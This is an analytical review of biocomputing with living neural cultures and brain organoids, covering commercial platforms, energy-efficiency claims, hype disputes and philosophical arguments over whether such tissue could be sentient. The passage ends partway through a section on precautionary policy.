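Both camps expect living neurons to learn from fewer examples than software needs. Smirnova and colleagues note that people learn to judge whether two things are the same or different from about 10 examples, and honeybees from about 100, whereas in a 2018 study a machine-learning system still failed after 10 million. AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go, trained on 160,000 games. A person playing five hours a day would need more than 175 years to play that many.

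These comparisons are dated and would be weak support even if they were current. A person who learns a new task from 10 examples has already spent years looking at things, and a honeybee has a nervous system that evolved for the purpose. A fresh culture has no experience and little structure. The direct evidence for cultures, a comparison of DishBrain with game-playing algorithms, covers only the first few minutes of practice. In Spichak (2026), *Biocomputing*, even Hartung says that a biocomputer that really learns might need several years of training, much as people do, and that this will limit its uses.

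### Drug tests and animal experiments

The most practical argument for building these systems is medical. Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues (2023) point out in *The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence* that neural systems exist to process information and respond to it, while standard laboratory tests check whether cells carry the right markers and fire. A drug could leave the markers and firing normal and still impair learning. A culture in a closed loop allows something closer to a behavioural test, using human cells and no animals. Testing on rodents is slow and expensive, and zebrafish, which can be tested faster, are less like humans.

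Smirnova and colleagues have similar hopes for dementia, which affects more than 55 million people. They blame the poor record of Alzheimer's drugs partly on animal models that reproduce only some features of the disease. Organoids grown from patients' cells might do better. Barros and colleagues describe another use, checking whether a chemical that might harm the developing brain changes an organoid's plasticity.

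According to Spichak, researchers already use the commercial platforms to test how experimental drugs affect learning in organoids. But a drug's effect on learning can only be measured against a stable baseline. The Santa Cruz organoids drifted over hours, and Agarwal (2025), in *Scientists want to build 'living' computers*, reports that no two organoids behave the same way. Laboratories can work around this by using many organoids, but Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues acknowledge that they also have to show that the results predict what happens in patients. Kagan and colleagues add that most existing stem-cell lines come from people of European ancestry, so a drug that works on these cells may work differently in other people.

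Their ethical argument rests on the subsidiarity principle, under which researchers should run a test on whatever has the lowest moral status among the options that would work. If a culture can replace a monkey or a mouse, the researcher should use the culture. The argument is good as long as the culture matters less than the animal, and few people today would deny that a flat layer of cells does.

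However, this principle supports only part of what the builders are doing. Cortical Labs also wants to use neurons for cybersecurity and fraud detection, where the principle would presumably favour the usual alternative, a silicon chip.

### An ethicist in the laboratory

The Johns Hopkins group practises what it calls embedded ethics, in which ethicists join the research team and discuss problems during the work instead of reviewing a finished proposal from outside. Spichak reports that an ethicist attends all of Hartung's laboratory meetings, even though Hartung thinks the experiments are still far from producing anything that should concern ethicists. Smirnova told Agarwal that the group has also begun work on rules like those for animal research, with review boards and protocols to prevent suffering. Such rules could limit an organoid's age or the kinds of experiment allowed on it.

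An ethicist who attends every meeting will hear about a new experiment before anyone has spent a year on it, when the design is still easy to change. An outside committee usually sees only what the researchers submit. But the embedded ethicists' task is to identify, discuss and analyse problems, and it doesn't give them the power to stop an experiment. Working closely with a team may also make it harder to tell colleagues that their project should end.

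Smirnova and colleagues concede that ethicists can't speak for the public. They therefore want members of the public to judge proposed uses, including groups with a particular stake, such as neurodiversity advocates. They also expect the ethical problem to get harder as brain models improve, which they call the Greely dilemma, after the legal scholar Henry Greely. Researchers build these models because experiments on human brains would be wrong, but the better a model becomes, the more the same objection applies to it.

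Kagan goes further and argues that the cultures can help answer the ethical questions. In *Embodied Neural Systems Can Enable Iterative Investigations of Morally Relevant States*, Kagan, Loeffler and colleagues (2024) propose studying morally relevant states step by step, using neural tissue in a closed loop. Kagan and Loeffler work at Cortical Labs. Their co-authors are Lomax Boyd, of Johns Hopkins's bioethics institute, and the philosopher Julian Savulescu.

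It is hard to tell which feature of an animal's brain produces which ability, because when experimenters change one part, other parts compensate. A culture has far fewer parts, which should make this easier. Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues describe a continuum of systems, from single layers of cells to complicated assemblies of organoids. They also describe a cycle for studying them, in which researchers take a theory, work out what it predicts, build a system to test the prediction, revise the theory and repeat.

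If a theory holds that some morally relevant capacity requires feedback between two brain regions, a laboratory could grow assembloids with and without that connection, keep everything else the same, and see whether the capacity appears only in the connected ones. If it does, the next experiment could weaken the connection or remove one type of cell. By starting with simple systems and working up, researchers might notice the capacity when it first appears in a weak form. Without such work, a company might discover it in a large system that it had already sold.

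The best argument for building these systems now is that a ban would also stop research that could show whether a ban is needed. This argument works well for capacities that researchers can measure from outside, such as memory or a consistent preference for one input over another. For experience itself, it depends on a marker that people trust, and a series of careful steps cannot supply one if every step relies on the same disputed measure. An experiment that found suffering would also have caused some, but the same is true of pain research on animals, which many countries allow within limits.

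### Products, sites and funders

Cortical Labs launched the CL1 in March 2025 and sold it that year for $35,000 a unit. Each unit contains the chip and the equipment that keeps the cells alive by filtering waste and controlling the temperature. Customers can buy the hardware and grow their own neurons, rent time on the company's machines, or pay Cortical Labs to run the whole experiment. Renters write ordinary Python code in a web browser. Earlier this year a graduate student got the system to play the 1993 shooting game *Doom* during a hackathon, and Kagan sees this as proof that people with little experience can build something in 7 to 10 days.

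Cortical Labs now groups the units into what it calls biological data centres. *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reported in March that the company had unveiled the first, in Melbourne. The article said the technology was years or decades away from challenging mainstream chips. The Melbourne site has 120 units, and TechSpot reports a target of up to 1,000 for Singapore, to be added in phases.

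Singapore so far has 20 biological computers, all in a single rack at the National University of Singapore's medical school. The school grows the cells and showed the prototype to about 80 guests on 6 August 2026. DayOne, a data-centre company, designed and supports the infrastructure. Entrepreneur's *DayOne Moves Biological Computing From Lab to Server Rack in Singapore* describes the rack as a working research installation and a first step towards a commercial site, with expansion depending on performance. Hon Weng Chong, the chief executive of Cortical Labs, says in NUS Medicine's announcement (2026) that biological computing "supplements AI in areas where data is sparse". The company is still trying to "uncover the use cases" where this matters most, so the rack is a search for customers as well as a scientific experiment.

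FinalSpark, a Swiss company, has offered remote access to organoids since 2023. Its founders, Fred Jordan and Martin Kutter, wanted to build a thinking machine with artificial neural networks but found progress too slow and energy use too high. Access to their Neuroplatform cost $1,000 a month in 2025, though nine universities received it free. Users can stimulate the organoids electrically or expose them to dopamine and serotonin. A group at the University of Bristol used the platform to tell Braille letters apart with 83 per cent accuracy, and FinalSpark has connected it to a language model that designs and runs experiments. Jordan thinks the biggest unsolved problem is how to train the organoids. Engineers can set the weights of an artificial network, but an organoid's connections keep changing, and its cells fire even without stimulation.

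Other companies include Koniku in the United States, which also works on computing with neurons, and AxoSim, which licenses Hartung's organoid patent. Public funding is modest. The US National Science Foundation gave $15 million over seven years to *Mind in Vitro*, a project led by the University of Illinois, and the European Commission gave €3.5 million to the NEU-ChiP project. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has also funded organoid computing.

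Even basic facts about the hardware are uncertain. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) reports 16 million neurons in the Singapore rack, or 800,000 per unit. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) reports about 200,000 per unit for the same rack, or 4 million in total. The research papers on the CL1 also give conflicting neuron counts.

Both figures may be right for different cultures. The number of neurons depends on how many cells a laboratory puts on the chip and how many survive. The mixed cultures in the Cortical Labs and Honda project started with 100,000 neurons of each of two types, or 200,000 in total, while DishBrain's mouse cultures had about 800,000. The count for Singapore remains unresolved because the university's announcement doesn't include one.

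### The energy claim

Smirnova and colleagues compare the human brain with Frontier, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2022. Frontier performs about 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a second and draws 21 megawatts. By one rough estimate, the brain works at a similar speed on 20 watts, about a millionth of the power. They combine this advantage in power with the brain's advantage in data and conclude that a machine needs 10 billion times as much energy as a brain to learn a new task.

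Agarwal, citing data from Johns Hopkins, reports that biocomputing could cut the energy use of AI by "1 million to 10 billion times". The two numbers match the ratios above, which describe a whole human brain, and nobody got them by measuring an organoid. Smirnova and colleagues warn that the comparisons only illustrate how efficient the brain is, and that an organoid system would have very different power needs, especially given the energy that cell culture takes.

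How different can be worked out from the CL1. According to Stan (2026), in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*, the company's own figures are about 25 watts for one unit and between 800 and 1,000 for a full rack. If cultured neurons use as much power as neurons in the brain, the cells in one unit need

$$\frac{20\ \text{W}}{86\times10^{9}}\times 800{,}000 \approx 0.0002\ \text{W}$$

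or a quarter of that with 200,000 cells. The unit as a whole therefore draws more than 100,000 times as much power as its neurons. Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers* passed on a claim that the CL1 uses less energy than a calculator, which could be true of the cells but not of the box.

The next table shows the power needed to keep 86 billion neurons, about as many as in a human brain, in such units. The last row assumes that the Johns Hopkins group reaches its target of 10 million cells, that all of them are neurons, and that they fit in a box that still draws 25 watts.

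| Neurons per unit | Units needed | Total power | Compared with Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 430,000 | 10.8 MW | about half |
| 800,000 | 107,500 | 2.7 MW | about an eighth |
| 10 million | 8,600 | 0.2 MW | about a hundredth |

With current cultures, the millionfold advantage shrinks to between twofold and eightfold. Even that range probably overstates it, because 100,000 separate dishes wouldn't compute like a brain, and the 25 watts leave out the energy used during the months of incubation before a culture is ready. The last row shows why the builders want larger cultures. Most of the power goes to life support, which may not have to grow in proportion to the number of cells.

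Efficiency is useful work per joule, so comparing power draw alone is not enough. Stan notes that a conventional server rack draws several kilowatts and an AI rack can draw more than a hundred, but those racks also do far more computing.

The smell-tracking task described earlier allows a rough comparison of energy use. A CL1 culture took two seconds to read the sensor and choose a move, which at 25 watts is 50 joules. The small conventional program that learned the same task needs perhaps a few dozen multiplications per move. A processor drawing 25 watts could do that at least a million times a second, using at most 25 millionths of a joule per move. By this estimate, the living system used about two million times as much energy per move. The culture learned faster, but it would have needed about two million times fewer moves than the program to use less energy overall.

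This is one toy task, and a task that suits neurons better could give a different result, but somebody has to measure it. The Singapore partners promised lower power use in their announcement but gave no energy figures, and in October Nexithon Technologies reported that no published benchmark yet supported the claim. Spichak's article calls biocomputers more efficient than any supercomputer, citing an analysis of rat brains, which supposedly use "30 watts of power a day". A watt is already a rate, and 30 watts is more than a human brain uses.

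### The dispute over hype

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from other organoid scientists. In November 2025 a group of them met ethicists and lawyers at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists debated the safety of genetic engineering in 1975. STAT's *Why 'organoid intelligence' is causing a stir among scientists* (2025), a news item on Megan Molteni's report from the meeting, reports that they fear the term "organoid intelligence" and other claims by biocomputing firms could cause a backlash. The article's opening, reposted as the Lifeboat Foundation's *Brain organoid pioneers fear inflated claims about biocomputing could backfire*, explains that the field's founders developed organoids to study psychiatric and developmental disorders, and that for them the interest in computing has been "a rather unwelcome development".

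*Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), the report of the 2025 Asilomar Conference, describes patients' advocates who don't want research to slow down and who worry that an ethical failure could reduce public support for it. It gives claims of having created sentience as an example of overstatement that damages the whole field. Journalists share the blame for such overstatement with researchers who want funding and university press offices that want coverage. Sceptics at the conference also asked whether biocomputing meets a real need or is a technology in search of applications.

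Guo-li Ming, who uses organoids grown from patients' tumours to choose cancer treatments, told Michigan Public (*Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease*, 2026) that media coverage has led some people to believe laboratories have "brains growing in a petri dish".

Nestor and Wilson (2025), in *Assessing the Utility of Organoid Intelligence*, want researchers to drop the term "organoid intelligence". They call it a category mistake, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's name for putting something in the wrong logical class. Intact brains that think and feel have organised electrical activity, but tissue with similar activity doesn't necessarily belong in the same class. The two also fear that talk of intelligence will bring regulation based on speculation. Even if the programme aims only at learning and computing, they argue, these are steps towards consciousness,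 and the debate will turn to it anyway.

The charge of a category mistake is fair against anyone who infers sentience from brain waves, but weaker against a claim that an organoid's performance improved with feedback, which researchers can measure. Nestor and Wilson also cite Eroom's law, the observation that the cost of developing a new drug has doubled about every nine years, to warn that promising biological systems often fail to scale. The law is only an analogy for computing, because much of a drug's cost comes from clinical trials and safety standards that a biocomputer wouldn't face.

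Researchers who build these systems reply that they use mental terms in a limited sense. Smirnova and colleagues write that terms such as "cognition" and "sentience" can't be transferred directly from people to cell cultures, and that they use them only for the underlying basic functions. They chose "organoid intelligence" as a counterpart to "artificial intelligence", a term that has also always been used without proof of a mind. Barros and colleagues admit that the field has no common vocabulary, and Kagan has called for researchers to agree on one. The STAT newsletter Morning Rounds introduced the Johns Hopkins work in *What would 'organoid intelligence' look like?* (2025) with the quotation "We're not trying to create a mind in a dish".

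The reply would be more convincing if the builders kept to the limited sense. In the same editorial, Barros and colleagues write that the field is "on the brink of creating living, thinking systems". Smirnova and colleagues open their plan by saying that biocomputing could be faster and more powerful than silicon. NUS Medicine credits "brain-like organoids" with the promised energy savings, although the published CL1 experiments described earlier used flat cultures. On its website, Cortical Labs sells "actual intelligence" and tells customers that its neurons "taught themselves" to play Pong and need minimal energy and training data "to master complex tasks".

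## The case that these cultures have no mind to protect

The neurons might feel something even if companies exaggerate what their products can do, so sceptics about consciousness need an argument about the tissue itself. *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* (Croxford and Bayne, 2024) gives the most careful one. It discusses organoids that receive no sensory input and produce no motor output, which it calls disembodied.

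Proponents of this view argue that nobody has enough reason to suspect consciousness in such organoids for precautions to be appropriate, though they don't claim to prove that it is absent. Their standard is "reasonable suspicion", which requires consciousness to be a live possibility on assumptions that experts broadly share. Newborn babies, many animals and some patients with severe brain damage meet this standard. Being unable to rule consciousness out isn't enough, because some theories leave it open even for plants.

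Croxford and Bayne cite a review that found 22 neurobiological theories of consciousness. Because these theories disagree about which organoids could be conscious, they look for constraints that most theories accept instead of applying a single theory. They propose one constraint about embodiment and one about representation.

### The embodiment argument

The argument from embodiment has three premises and a conclusion:

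1. Precautions are appropriate only if there is a reasonable suspicion of consciousness.
2. Only a brain with a history of having a body, and of sensing and acting on the world, has a real chance of being conscious.
3. A disembodied organoid has no such history.
4. So there is no reasonable suspicion that it is conscious, and precautions are not appropriate.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second premise, which is weaker than some philosophers would like. In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, Thompson and Cosmelli (2011) argue that consciousness is something a whole organism does in dealing with its surroundings. On their view, a brain without a body doesn't have experiences, just as a stomach without a body doesn't digest. If they are right, disembodied organoids have no experiences, but Croxford and Bayne choose not to rely on this view. Many philosophers think of perception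 as an internal state that represents the world, and dreams and thoughts are even harder to describe as relations to one's surroundings.

Their own premise is about how brains develop, and they think it should persuade even someone who believes that conscious states are just brain states. Such a person has to accept that many brain states are not conscious, such as those of dreamless sleep and deep sedation. To be conscious, an organoid would therefore need the right kind of activity, and the only brains known to produce it developed in bodies. In a fetus, genes lay down the first connections, and activity from the senses and muscles then prunes some and strengthens others.

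Croxford and Bayne illustrate this with cataracts. People born with cataracts in both eyes who have them removed after age ten never gain sharp vision and have trouble perceiving shapes. People who develop cataracts as adults see normally as soon as surgeons remove them, even decades later. The same point explains why vivid dreams, which occur when the brain is largely cut off from the senses, don't show that an organoid could have experiences. A dreaming brain has had years of waking life, and an organoid has had none.

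Some organoids produce bursts of synchronised activity that resemble the brain waves of premature babies. Croxford and Bayne reply that these bursts may be a general precondition for cognitive development and have no direct link to consciousness. These organoids were also highly simplified models of a single brain region.

The embodiment argument is good, but its evidence supports a weaker conclusion than its proponents draw. Until organoids existed, every brain had developed in a body, so nobody could have observed a conscious brain that hadn't. The argument therefore depends on the developmental evidence, and the cataract patients do see, though badly. Their case suggests that a brain without sensory input would lack the kinds of experience people have, but it doesn't show that such a brain would have no experience at all.

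Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* that organoids follow the same genetic programme as a fetal brain and that the limits on their growth are temporary. They conclude that sceptics should explain why consciousness would be the one function that fails to appear. Croxford and Bayne answer that part of the normal programme depends on signals from the body. Wood and colleagues also restrict their argument to assembloids and organoids with several brain regions, so it gives no reason to worry about a flat culture on a chip.

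### The representation argument

The other constraint is that only systems with representations can be conscious. A representation is a state that stands for something, as a mark on a map stands for a town. Most theories of consciousness assume that experiences are representations of some kind, though they disagree about which kind.

Croxford and Bayne argue that nothing is a representation unless something uses it as one. Seaweed on a beach might happen to spell "dragon", but it isn't a word unless someone reads it. They consider it exceedingly unlikely that anything in a current disembodied organoid uses the organoid's activity as a representation. Resembling the part of the human cortex that maps the body would not be enough to give organoid tissue the same meaning, because a 3D-printed model of that cortex would have the same structure and still represent nothing unless someone used it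 to.

This argument depends partly on the previous one, about embodiment. Cells in an organoid respond to each other, so one group could in principle use another's signals. Croxford and Bayne doubt that this ability would develop without input from a body or an environment.

Some theories impose neither constraint. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how much information a system generates as a unified whole, allows for conscious organoids. Croxford and Bayne point out that it also allows for conscious thermostats, so anyone who takes precautions for organoids on this basis should take them for thermostats too. That doesn't quite follow, because the theory measures consciousness by degree, and a supporter could hold that an organoid has enough to matter while a thermostat doesn't.

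### The organoids they exempt

Croxford and Bayne limit their conclusion to disembodied organoids and exempt three kinds of system:

- organoids implanted in animals
- assembloids that include sensory or motor tissue, such as a retinal or spinal organoid
- "cyborg" assembloids, which are connected to a robot or computer

They think there may be a strong case for precautions with such systems, although whether any of the systems is conscious is a further question.

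Researchers have already transplanted human organoids into the brains of newborn rats, in an experiment described in *Why brain organoids are not conscious yet* (Kosik, 2024). The human cells responded when the rats' senses were stimulated, and activating the cells with light could make the rats seek a reward. The worry here is mainly about the rat, which can suffer and which animal-research rules already cover.

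*Human brain organoids and their ethical issues* shows how quickly reassurances can become outdated. In October 2022, a group of ethicists and scientists argued that giving organoids a blood supply would not automatically call for new rules, even if researchers transplanted them into animals' brains. Six days earlier, another team had reported the first functional integration of transplanted human organoids. The group's conclusion may still have been right, since it relied on the grafts' size, cell types and architecture.

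### Size, structure and blood supply

A simpler reason to doubt that organoids have minds is that they aren't much like brains. The legal scholar Henry Greely compares them to a broom closet or stairwell, which nobody would mistake for a skyscraper. In Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026), he says that organoids are too small and, more importantly, "don't have the right architecture". According to Wood and colleagues, Greely finds that they lack a symmetrical cortex with distinct lobes, a cerebellum and a hippocampus. Kosik adds that the tissue matures incompletely and usually lacks microglia, the brain's immune cells.

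Greely doesn't expect this to hold forever. An assembloid of 20 carefully chosen organoids could be about the size of a mouse brain, and he is "pretty damn sure that mice feel pain". But it might have fewer neurons than a mouse brain, which has roughly 70 million. At 100,000 cells per organoid, the figure given earlier, the assembloid would have only 2 million cells. Wood and colleagues put a typical organoid at tens of millions of neurons, which would give the assembloid more than the mouse. Arguments from size are hard to assess while published counts differ a hundredfold.

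*Neural Organoids* (2026), an article in the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics*, bases a policy argument on these shortcomings. Calls for precaution often start from the claim that organoids could possibly be sentient. "Possible" can mean that something isn't ruled out or that there is a realistic chance of it, and only a realistic chance justifies restricting research. The article therefore sets the threshold for restrictions at a non-trivial likelihood, based on evidence, that a particular type of organoid can have experiences that feel good or bad.

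The article considers three ways of reaching that threshold and finds that none succeeds:

- **Analogy with animals.** Cortical organoids have no nociceptors, the nerve endings that detect damage. They don't combine information from different senses, and they have no behaviour that could suggest pain.
- **Theories of how brains produce consciousness.** Most of the well-supported theories assume a brain with specialised regions, so measurements designed for such brains may be unreliable in organoids.
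- **Panpsychism**, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter. Even if it is true, it doesn't tell anyone whether the tiny experiences of a few cells matter morally.

The article expects little change soon because organoids that lack blood vessels and are only a few millimetres wide can hold only a limited number of cells and can't develop a very complicated structure. A working circuit between the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, and the cortex would be a warning sign if more than one theory of consciousness also predicted experience in that tissue. Researchers would then have to justify continuing the work.

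This is a sensible standard for disease research on single organoids, but it fits biocomputers less well. The lack of a blood supply doesn't limit a flat culture, because the nutrient liquid reaches every cell. A flat culture stays below the threshold because its structure is simple, and that reason is stronger for a flat layer than for an organoid.

The article also treats behaviour unevenly. Researchers count it as evidence of pain if an injured animal learns to give itself painkillers, but the article concludes that an organoid that learned to do the same would merely be responding to a signal. There is a case for treating the two differently, since the animal also has nociceptors and a brain that integrates their signals. But if the lack of behaviour counts against organoids, behaviour should carry some weight when it appears.

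### The nearer problems

A different complaint is that the debate about consciousness wastes attention. *Integrating neural organoids and AI* (Harris, McGivern and colleagues, 2026) examines organoids combined with AI models that may plan experiments, analyse the data or control the stimulation. It grades the risks by the evidence for them, and rates algorithmic bias, contaminated cell lines and privacy disputes as "observed" because they have already happened in related fields. It rates consciousness as only "possible", which it defines as speculation with no evidence for or against.

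They blame the imbalance on exaggerated publicity, on the vividness of a "mini-brain" that wakes up, and on worries imported from debates about AI. They name these nearer problems:

- **Data and consent.** Donors may agree to the use of their cells for diagnosis but not to the use of their data for training a company's AI model.
- **Faulty research.** An AI model can invent steps in a protocol or mislabel healthy tissue as diseased.
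- **Unsafe control.** A program told to increase spiking could stimulate the tissue again and again, because the electrodes record each pulse as something like a large spike.
- **Credit for learning.** Users may think the organoid has learned when the AI model has.
- **Medical errors.** Doctors may trust a wrong diagnosis or drug recommendation, and it is unclear who would be liable.
- **Unequal access.** Poorer countries may get the technology late, or without proper validation.

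Two of these problems already affect biocomputers. In DishBrain's pilot studies, chips without cells seemed to play too well, for much the same reason that a program could inflate its spike count. The pole-balancing experiment combined a learning algorithm with living tissue. To separate the algorithm's learning from the tissue's, Harris and colleagues suggest pairing the same AI model with different organoids and the same organoid with different models, and checking the tissue under a microscope for structural change.

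Some evidence suggests that consciousness dominates public discussion. *Media portrayal of ethical and social issues in brain organoid research* reports that 61 per cent of the articles sampled discussed artificial consciousness, 5 per cent discussed ownership and 1 per cent discussed the accuracy of the models. These figures measure news coverage, not regulation or research funding, and they don't show that one topic displaced the others. Speculation about consciousness hasn't led to heavy regulation. According to Wood and colleagues, the main international society for stem-cell research exempts brain organoids from some of its ethical oversight because it sees no biological evidence of consciousness or pain.

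Harris and colleagues also compare organoids with brain tissue that surgeons have removed from patients. This tissue can be larger than an organoid, has a mature structure, and may have helped form memories. Yet people generally assume that it isn't conscious and has no moral status. The comparison is a fair challenge to anyone who worries only about organoids. But that assumption isn't based on a test, so it isn't strong evidence about organoids.

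The complaint about priorities works only if consciousness is unlikely in these cultures. Harris and colleagues think it is unlikely, but they call the usual arguments, which rest on the cultures' lack of bodies and senses, "too simplistic". They leave open what a better argument would be.

### Whether a game supplies a body

Croxford and Bayne wrote about tissue cut off from the world, whereas a biocomputer in a closed loop receives signals from a task and acts on that task. Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) point out in *Playing Brains* that some ethicists had considered organoids less of a concern because they had no inputs or outputs. DishBrain had both, and Milford and colleagues think that it may not be conscious but that improved versions very possibly could be.

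Cortical Labs has encouraged the comparison with a body. The title of the DishBrain paper describes the neurons as "embodied in a simulated game-world". *The Technology Opportunities and Challenges of SBI* (2023), a manuscript of the review by Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues, defines embodiment as the ability to act on an external environment and be acted on by it through a closed loop. If this is the kind of embodiment consciousness requires, the company has given it to its cultures.

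Croxford and Bayne's wording allows two readings. Their formal constraint requires a history of both embodiment and sensorimotor interaction, but their summary requires neural states to have adapted to "regulating a body or tracking the contingencies of its environment." A culture that plays Pong arguably does some tracking, but it has no body to regulate.

#### If sensorimotor coupling is enough

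If tracking an environment is enough to meet the constraint, a culture that plays Pong meets it, because the pulses it receives depend partly on what it has just done. It makes little difference that the ball is simulated. So the embodiment argument wouldn't cover closed-loop cultures. Croxford and Bayne seem to accept this, since they exempt assembloids connected to a computer.

It doesn't follow that these cultures are conscious. The constraint is only a minimum requirement, and even a robot vacuum cleaner tracks its surroundings. The developmental evidence also involves more than a connection, because it concerns brains shaped by long experience. DishBrain's cultures played for only 20 minutes at a time and retained little or nothing between sessions. Kosik doubts that they learned much, and concludes only that stimulation can alter the connections between neurons, "with weak statistical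 support".

Current cultures therefore have very little of the history that the constraint requires, but engineers are trying to give them more. A culture that practised for months and kept what it learned would be a commercial success, and would also be much harder to dismiss on grounds of embodiment. Kosik accepts that the question will become more serious as researchers combine closed loops and robotic attachments with more brain-like circuits.

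#### If the body must be kept alive

Thompson and Cosmelli require much more than a connection to a task. They define a body as a system that sustains itself and controls its own sensory and motor contact with the world. To show why a brain needs one, they consider what it would take to keep a brain alive in a vat. The blood supply would have to adjust from moment to moment to whichever cells were active. The brain would also have to control the devices that stimulated it, or the stimulation would upset its internal balance. Engineers who met these requirements would have built a substitute body.

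The CL1 is much closer to an ordinary vat, because the neurons don't regulate the equipment that keeps them alive. People also choose which signals the neurons receive and what effect their activity has. Each cell works to stay alive, as all living cells do, but how the culture plays the game doesn't affect its survival, because it gets the same nutrients whether it wins or loses.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, describes a related view that a conscious machine would need "something at stake": it would have to maintain itself, have real metabolic needs and act on feelings about its own condition. A neural culture has metabolic needs, which a computer program lacks, but it can't act to meet them. The view also ties good and bad feelings to how well an organism is keeping itself alive. If that is correct, the random pulses that researchers call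 "punishment" don't hurt, because they carry no information about the culture's survival.

On this reading, a larger culture or a harder game would make no difference. A different kind of loop might matter, such as one in which the neurons' activity controlled their own supply of oxygen and glucose. None of the experiments described earlier did this, but a laboratory could try, because the device already contains the life-support equipment. Thompson and Cosmelli would probably want much finer regulation before they called the result a body.

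The stricter reading excludes every current biocomputer, but it relies on the kind of theory that Croxford and Bayne avoided because too few experts accept it. The looser reading has broader support, but it does not exclude closed-loop cultures. Sceptics who want to reassure people about biocomputers without choosing between these readings need a separate argument, and the best one available is that the cultures are very simple.

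Cortical Labs makes this argument itself in *Neurons Embodied in a Virtual World* (Kagan, Duc and colleagues, 2022), which opposes precautions when there is no evidence of consciousness. Frederic Gilbert, a co-author, also co-wrote the paper by Harris and colleagues. Kagan, Duc and colleagues compare the complexity of a flat culture to that of hydrozoans, small relatives of jellyfish that few people consider conscious. They compare the most complex organoids to arthropods, the group that includes insects and crabs, and note that most countries give these animals little or no protection. This comparison is less reassuring than intended, because some researchers now argue that crabs, and even insects, probably feel pain.

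## The case for precaution while the question is open

The British government had to decide how to treat crabs before anyone could prove that they feel pain. While drafting the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, it asked a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch to review the evidence on crabs, octopuses and their relatives. Birch (2024) explains in *The Edge of Sentience* that no single finding could prove or rule out sentience in these animals, so the team looked for signs that make it more or less likely.

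Several philosophers argue that nobody can rule out that laboratories will soon grow neural organoids capable of experience, that bad experiences would be a serious harm, and that some protections require few resources. They conclude that people should adopt those protections before the science is settled.

Birch illustrates the danger of waiting with the case of Kate Bainbridge, who at 26 developed an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord and was unresponsive for about five months. Her carers wrongly presumed she was unconscious and never explained her feeding tube to her. When she could communicate again, she reported that she had been in pain and frightened, and had tried to escape by holding her breath. But Bainbridge had an adult human brain that still went through cycles of sleep and waking, which gave her doctors far more reason to suspect experience than anyone has with a dish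 of neurons. Advocates of precaution disagree about how to tell which tissue deserves similar caution.

### Sentience candidates

In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) recommends asking whether a system is a sentience candidate, an "investigation priority" or neither, instead of asking whether it is sentient. A system is a sentience candidate if the evidence implies "a realistic possibility of sentience" that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. A system that falls short may still be an investigation priority if further research could plausibly make it a candidate and people already affect it in ways that would then matter.

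Everything then depends on which possibilities are realistic. *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* (Birch, 2024) sets out five positions on what sentience requires, from the most demanding to the least:

1. brain mechanisms that only primates have
2. mechanisms that only the mammalian neocortex has (the neocortex is the layered outer part of the brain)
3. the neocortex in mammals, or something that does the same job in other animals, such as birds
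4. structures below the cortex, including the midbrain, in vertebrates only
5. those structures, or something that does the same job in other animals, such as insects

Scientists disagree about which position is right, but Birch thinks they should all accept that each has some evidence for it. A theory that required language would be too demanding, because people who temporarily lose language after a brain injury can often describe later what they experienced during that time. A theory that implied a spinal cord could feel by itself would be too permissive.

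The five positions agree that a human being without a working brainstem cannot be sentient. Some hold that the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, produces experience, while the others hold that the cortex produces it but needs the midbrain to do so. Doctors rely on this agreement when they remove organs from brain-dead donors. Current organoids usually consist of cortical tissue with no working brainstem, so Birch concludes that they are not sentience candidates. Their small size is a poor reason for the same conclusion, since Birch counts bees as candidates, and a bee has only about a million neurons, roughly as many as a DishBrain chip.

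The same agreement suggests that the answer would change if an organoid grew a working brainstem, or connected to one, that regulated arousal and produced sleep-wake cycles. Under what Birch calls the brainstem rule, such an organoid would become a sentience candidate. The connection could be to animal tissue. In a 2019 experiment, organoids grown for a year beside a piece of mouse spinal cord connected to it and made the attached muscle contract. A future experiment could use a mouse's brainstem instead.

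An artificial brainstem would also count, but according to Birch it would have to register and rank bodily needs, coordinate responses to them, regulate arousal and support sleep–wake cycles. The CL1's life-support equipment does none of this for its neurons. Engineers who wanted a more stable or adaptable culture might add these functions one at a time, however, and could end up with a sentience candidate without growing any brainstem cells. Birch wrote the rule for organoids, so it is harder to apply to a flat layer of neurons attached to such equipment.

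In the earlier *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle*, Birch and Browning (2021) set a lower bar. They would take precautions once an organoid contained structures sufficient for conscious experience according to any serious theory, even one with few supporters and fairly weak evidence. Their examples were a discernible midbrain, thalamus or cortical subplate (a layer beneath the fetal cortex). They believed the technology had not reached that point. But laboratories do grow organoids that model only the midbrain, as Wood and colleagues note, so the proposal might already cover some of them, depending on how well the midbrain has to work. The brainstem rule is clearer because researchers can look for sleep–wake cycles, but an organoid that fails it could still be a candidate under another theory.

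Birch also takes seriously the resemblance between the activity of some organoids and the brain waves of premature babies, even though these organoids lack a brainstem. In 2019 Trujillo and colleagues kept cortical organoids alive for ten months. Their statistical model, which estimated the babies' age from their brain waves, could also estimate the age of organoids older than 25 weeks more accurately than chance. This doesn't make the organoids equivalent to babies' brains, because the model relied on similarities and did not measure the differences. Birch treats the result as a "wake-up call" about how far organoids can develop if researchers leave them to grow.

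### Choosing a proportionate response

Calling something a sentience candidate doesn't settle what to do about it. Birch wants experts to decide whether a system is a candidate, and a panel of about 150 randomly chosen citizens to decide on the precautions, because how much risk to accept is a question of values on which scientists and ethicists have no special authority. The panel would put each proposed measure through four tests:

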